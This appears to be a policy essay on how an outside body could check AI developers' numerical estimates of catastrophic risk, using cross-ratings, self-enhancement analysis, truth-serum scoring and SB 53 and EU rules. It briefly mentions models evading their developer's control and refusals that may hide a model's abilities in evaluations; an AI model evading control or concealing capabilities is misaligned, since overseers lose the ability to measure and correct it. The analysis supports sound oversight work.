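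In an invented example, the outside body asks companies A to E, in order of release, how much their models added to the yearly risk of the catastrophe, starting from the tools of 2023. Each says 0.5 points, for a sum of 2.5. A forecaster estimates that the risk was 1% with the tools of 2023 and is 6% with all five models, an increase of 5 points. The answers fall 2.5 points short of that increase, and no assumption about how the models interact can explain the difference. This check is stricter than the earlier one on absolute risks, where five answers of 1% were consistent with any combined risk from 1% to 5%.

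A common baseline is not enough without an order in which to count the models. If each of the three companies with interchangeable models reports the risk its model would add to a world with no other models, each correctly reports 10 points. Those reports sum to 30 points, although the three models together add only 10.

The drawback of this order is that C needs to know how capable and how well protected A's and B's models are, because it must judge what its own model adds to a world that already contains them. If the sum seems too low, C may have judged its own model too leniently, or it may have overestimated the danger A and B had already created. The forecaster may also be wrong, or the companies may have private evidence that the forecaster lacks.

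The published frameworks don't yet allow this check. They contain no numerical marginal risks to add up, and their baselines range from the tools of 2021 to whatever models are available now. Until companies agree on a baseline and on the order in which to count their added risks, the total could be almost any size even if five companies each say they add almost nothing.

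## How could the questions be put so that a failed check shows whose answer is biased?

A failed check usually gives the observer one equation with several unknowns. If developers A, B and C claim shares of credit for a joint project that add up to 130%, their errors must total 30 points, but the observer can't tell from the sum whose errors they are, because each answer has its own unknown error. To find out, the observer has to ask more questions.

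Blame is easier to assign when the conflicting answers come from the same judge. For example, Anthropic's June system card contained two conflicting ratings of the same risk, so the mistake was clearly Anthropic's.

### What each developer would have to answer

The questions should name one harm and one time period, and ask for numerical answers. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, has a usable definition of the harm. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such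 as theft without meaningful human oversight.

The definition leaves out information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model. A developer that used this definition could therefore not argue that its own risk is small because its rivals' models give the same answers. The law sets no time span, so the outside body would have to add one, such as the next calendar year.

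Each developer would then give a figure for its own model, for each rival's model and for the whole group. A participant in an online forum about AI safety has proposed something similar, a page where each lab states both the risk from its own AI and the risk from all AI. In his made-up example, a lab's leaders see a chance of about 10% that AI will kill more than a billion people, and about 3% that an AI from their own lab will do so within five years. Only the second figure has a time limit, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the total risk the lab attributes to itself.

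An observer can use the figure for the group to check whether a developer's answers are consistent with each other. If A gives the three models risks of 1%, 4% and 4%, it must put the chance that at least one of them causes the harm between 4% and 9%. If A says 3%, its answers are incoherent, whatever B and C say. This would prove that A made an error, but not that A favors itself.

The order of the questions matters too. In the handgrip experiment, people who first estimated their teammates' shares claimed less for themselves. An outside body should therefore ask each developer about its rivals' models first if it wants the least biased answers, and about the developer's own model first if it wants to measure the bias.

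Developers may refuse to take part. Another participant in the forum pointed out that a lab that admitted to a 10% chance of killing a billion people might lose customers to one that admitted nothing. A third replied that the heads of some labs had already given alarming figures in interviews without any obvious loss of business. The labs could publish on the same day, although agreeing to do so might raise problems under competition law.

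### Nine answers about three models

Suppose that A, B and C agree to answer, and give these yearly risks in percent (all invented). Each row contains one developer's answers.

| Rater | A's model | B's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Average of the two rivals | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

The three self-ratings average 1.0%, and the six ratings by rivals average 3.83%. If each model has one true yearly risk and all nine answers are right, the three numbers in each column should be the same. At most two answers can be right about A's model, two about B's and one about C's, so at least four of the nine are wrong.

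Private evidence could explain such a gap in one year, but not a gap in the same direction year after year.

Even a lasting gap has two possible explanations. All three models may carry a 1% risk, and every developer may be exaggerating the risk of its competitors' models. Or the rivals' averages may be right, and every developer may be understating its own model's risk by 2 to 3.5 points. Any mixture of the two also fits. The table shows only the sum of the two biases, which averages 2.83 points.

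In principle, events could show which explanation is right. Assuming that the three risks are independent, the chance of a year without an incident is 97% if the self-ratings are right and 89% if the rivals' averages are right. But it would take about 34 years without an incident for that record to be twenty times as probable under the self-ratings as under the rivals' averages. The test would be quicker with a smaller and more frequent harm.

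A rater with no stake in the answer could help much earlier. If an outside evaluator rated the three models at 3%, 4% and 4%, the self-ratings would look too low. If it rated each model at 1%, the developers' ratings of their rivals would look too high. But outsiders can be biased too. *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses* argues that people's self-descriptions and other people's descriptions of them are both open to bias, and measures behavior instead. A campaign group may gain from high estimates of risk, and an evaluator that depends on a developer for access may gain from low ones. An independent rater also needs access to the model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

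### Strict raters, safe models and self-favoring

The 2.83-point gap is an average, and the three developers may not contribute to it equally. Psychologists face the same problem when they want to know which people in a group overrate themselves. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) found two definitions of self-enhancement in the literature and argued that confusing them had led to a long debate. In the first, which they trace to Leon Festinger, self-enhancers see themselves more favorably than they see others; in the second, from Gordon Allport, more favorably than others see them.

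The two definitions give different results for our three developers. C favors itself least by the first definition, because it rates its own model 2.5 points below its rivals' models, compared with 3 points for both A and B. But C favors itself most by the second definition, because it rates its model 3.5 points below its rivals' ratings of that model, compared with 2 points for A and 3 for B.

Both definitions can mislabel a developer as self-enhancing. A developer whose model really is safer should rate its risk below that of the others, but the first definition counts this as self-enhancement. The second definition counts a developer as self-enhancing if it gives low risk figures to every model, even if it doesn't favor its own.

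Kwan and colleagues therefore split each self-rating into three parts. The perceiver effect is how highly a person rates people in general, and the target effect is how highly others tend to rate that person. The remainder is the person's unique self-perception. The method requires everyone to rate everyone else.

With three developers, we can do the calculation by hand. To predict how A would rate its own model if it treated it like any other, we first compare A with B. A rated C's model at 4% and B rated it at 5%, so A is one point milder. B rated A's model at 3%, so we predict that A would rate it at 2%. Next, we compare A with C. Both rated B's model at 4%, so they are equally strict. C rated A's model at 3%, so we predict that A would too. The two predictions average 2.5%. A actually rated its model at 1%, which is 1.5 points lower.

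In the table below, each expected self-rating is the rivals' overall average of 3.83 plus the two effects. All figures are in percentage points.

| Developer | Strictness as a rater | How its model is rated, relative to others | Expected self-rating | Actual self-rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.33 | −1.00 | 2.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| B | +0.33 | +0.33 | 4.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| C | 0 | +0.67 | 4.5 | 1 | −3.5 |

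All three developers gave themselves the same 1%, but A had the most reason to, because rivals gave its model the lowest average rating and A rates slightly mildly in general. B and C made much larger exceptions for themselves.

The last column still includes more than bias, because it also reflects anything a developer knows about its own model that its rivals don't, such as an unpublished safeguard. The target effect measures only a model's reputation among competitors, who may all be wrong about it in the same way. The method also can't separate self-favoring from hostility to rivals. If every developer had added two points to its ratings of the other models, each difference would overstate the developer's leniency toward itself by two points.

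Three raters are also too few for a reliable result. The calculation estimates five quantities (the average, two independent strictness effects and two independent effects for the models) from only six ratings of rivals. If B had put C's model at 4% instead of 5%, the differences would have been −2, −3 and −3. Five developers would supply 20 ratings of rivals for nine quantities, which would allow a much better test of whether the pattern fits.

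People also don't know all of their peers equally well. *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, a follow-up by Kwan, John and colleagues, compared the three-part method with the two older ones in four studies, one of which examined the effects of acquaintance. Developers likewise know little about some of their rivals, and a developer that has never tested a rival's model may rate it by reputation. The outside body should therefore let raters leave a cell empty.

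### Rewarding honesty without knowing the truth

The calculation so far accepts the answers as given, but a developer may not believe the resulting number. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that rewards honest answers even if nobody can check them. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

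This rule rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outside body asks several hundred safety engineers whether their employer's model has a yearly risk above 2%. The engineers all know that either 70% or 30% of them privately think so, and they start out thinking the two cases equally likely. An engineer who thinks the risk is above 2% should then give the 70% case a 70% chance. She should expect 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the engineers to say yes. An engineer who thinks the risk is lower should expect only 42% to say yes.

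If 70% do say yes, the predictions for yes average 53% and those for no average 46%. (They don't add up to 100% because Prelec's formula uses the geometric mean.) The score is the natural logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by its predicted share:

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 53% | 70% | +0.28 |
| No | 46% | 30% | −0.43 |

If only 30% say yes, the two scores swap. The engineer who thinks the risk is above 2% can therefore expect 0.7 × 0.28 − 0.3 × 0.43, or +0.07, for an honest yes and −0.22 for a false no. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that people take the predictions seriously too.

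*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. Invented items also provide a simpler way to catch an individual, because anyone who claims to recognize one is wrong regardless of how others answer. An outside body could likewise ask developers how well their models do on an invented safety benchmark.

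Peer prediction is a related method in which the payer uses each person's report to predict someone else's. Suppose two evaluators separately test a model that is equally likely to be flawed or sound, and each test gives the right result 80% of the time (again invented). If the first evaluator reports a flaw, the chance that the second also finds one is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the first reports no flaw, the chance that the second finds one is 32%. The payer uses the percentage that matches the first evaluator's report as the prediction, and pays her more when the prediction's squared error is smaller. If she has found a flaw, the expected squared error is 0.22 if she reports it and 0.35 if she hides it.

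But if the two evaluators agree beforehand to report that the model is sound, whatever they find, the error is always 0.32², or 0.10. Both then earn more than honest evaluators do, even if they know nothing about the model.

Such methods would work poorly with only a handful of AI developers. Prelec's proof covers very large groups, although the method has also worked in experiments with 30 to 50 people. In a group of three, each respondent determines a third of the actual result. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people, but it depends heavily on their having a common prior. Developers also talk to each other and have common interests, and no survey payment could match what a company gains from looking safe.

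The methods suit employees better than companies. An outside body could put the questions anonymously to safety staff at several developers, since the staff outnumber the companies and each person has less to gain. Anthropic's survey on automated research, with only 16 participants, would have been too small. Even a perfect truth serum would reveal only what the staff believe. If they sincerely underestimate the risk of the models they helped to build, it would reward them for reporting those low estimates.

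### How to pass without being right

A developer that knows how the outside body will calculate the result can adjust its answers. Suppose A lowers its ratings of the other two models from 4% to 1%, so it now rates every model at 1%. The method then classes A as an extremely mild rater and calculates an expected rating of −0.5% for A's own model. Since A said 1%, it now appears to rate its own model 1.5 points too harshly, whereas before it appeared 1.5 points too lenient. The results for B and C don't change.

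Comparing ratios instead of differences avoids the absurd negative risk and gives A an expected self-rating of 0.67%. But A still appears modest, so the trick still works. An independent evaluator's ratings would help by showing whether A was lenient with every model or B and C were too strict.

The trick has a drawback for A if the answers are public, because A has to tell its customers that its competitors' models are as safe as its own. Keeping the answers confidential removes that drawback. Confidentiality may make developers more candid about their own models, but it also makes it easier for them to manipulate the comparison by praising their rivals' models.

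Vague definitions also let a developer explain away a failed check. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. The company had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal might hide an ability. This is the cautious choice, but other developers don't have to make it. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 50 (invented numbers). A developer that counts as OpenAI did reports a success rate of 80%, and one that counts only completed tasks reports 30%. The outside body has to set such rules before anyone answers, or the developers will be rating different things.

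Developers could also coordinate their answers. If A, B and C decide to give every model 1%, the table passes every test in this section. Bank supervisors worry about a milder problem, that banks will move toward each other's estimates without agreeing to do so. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, explicitly lets signatories consider forecasts they made with other developers when estimating how soon their models will reach the next level of risk. Pooling knowledge may well make the estimates more accurate, but they are then no longer separate judgments, so an observer can learn little from the fact that they match.

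Like the coherence check, the comparison can't reveal that every figure is ten times too low. Developers may share such a bias without coordinating, because they hire from the same universities, use the same tests or all gain when the public thinks AI is safe. An outside rater who reads the same papers may also share it.

The best way to identify a biased developer is to include questions whose answers will soon be known, because comparing ratings alone can't show whose is biased. Besides asking about the risk of a catastrophe, the outside body could ask each developer to predict how many less serious incidents of a defined kind it will have in the next three months. A developer that repeatedly predicts one and has five is too optimistic, whatever its rivals predict. Its forecasts of catastrophes might still be sound, since they depend on different evidence, but outsiders would have a reason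 to doubt them.

### Who could collect the answers?

Governments already collect some of the information these checks need. SB 53 requires large developers (those with revenues above $500 million) to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment for models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

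But SB 53 doesn't require a probability, a rating of any rival or an estimate for the industry. A developer can comply with a summary that calls its risk "low". The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That exception would probably cover a developer whose self-rating was far below everyone else's rating, since the gap alone doesn't show that the self-rating was wrong, let alone dishonest.

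The EU's Code comes closer to what the outside body needs. Its signatories must estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They must consider a common list of risks, so an observer would at least be comparing the same categories. The Code also names market analyses of other models' capabilities as one way to gather information, so some developers may already be studying the rivals they would have to rate. However, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that the estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, which lets developers answer in words here too.

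The EU's AI Office has stronger means of getting answers than California does. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can restrict access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks. The office could plausibly use such a request to ask what a developer means by "low". It is less clear whether the office could make one developer rate another's model, because its powers concern each developer's own obligations.

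Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgment calls developers have to make, such as how to count refusals. Each developer would state its decision on each one and the reason for it. The office could then see which developers were consistent outliers. This would remove much of the vagueness that makes the present reports hard to compare, but it wouldn't produce probabilities.

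California may eventually provide raters without a stake in the result. SB 813 creates state-approved organizations that can verify an AI system's safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, that the criteria for approving the organizations are not due until May 2027, and that the register starts in 2029. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to make independent testing mandatory, with baseline standards set by the state. An auditor would help with this check only if it rated several developers' models on the same scale.

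### May a regulator pool confidential figures?

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them under California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but a California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments. The law doesn't clearly prevent an official entitled to read all the summaries from comparing them, but it doesn't provide for publishing the result, even without names.

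From January 2027, the law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report with anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If each developer had predicted how many such incidents it would have, outsiders could compare the sum of the predictions with the actual total, if the report gave one. They would learn whether the developers as a group had been too optimistic, but not which ones had been. The office has the developers' names, so it could check each prediction separately.

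In the EU, the AI Office must handle information from signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* under the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act. The Code also allows developers to agree to share information about risks, as long as they protect sensitive information. Developers could therefore consent to a pooled comparison, which would avoid much of the legal uncertainty.

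Publishing an average doesn't keep individual answers confidential in a group this small. If a regulator published the average self-rating of 1.0% for A, B and C, then A and B could combine their figures to work out C's exactly. The regulator could instead announce only whether the gap between self-ratings and ratings by rivals exceeded a limit set beforehand. If it did, the public would know that the developers' answers conflicted, and the regulator could ask the developers with the largest differences for their evidence.
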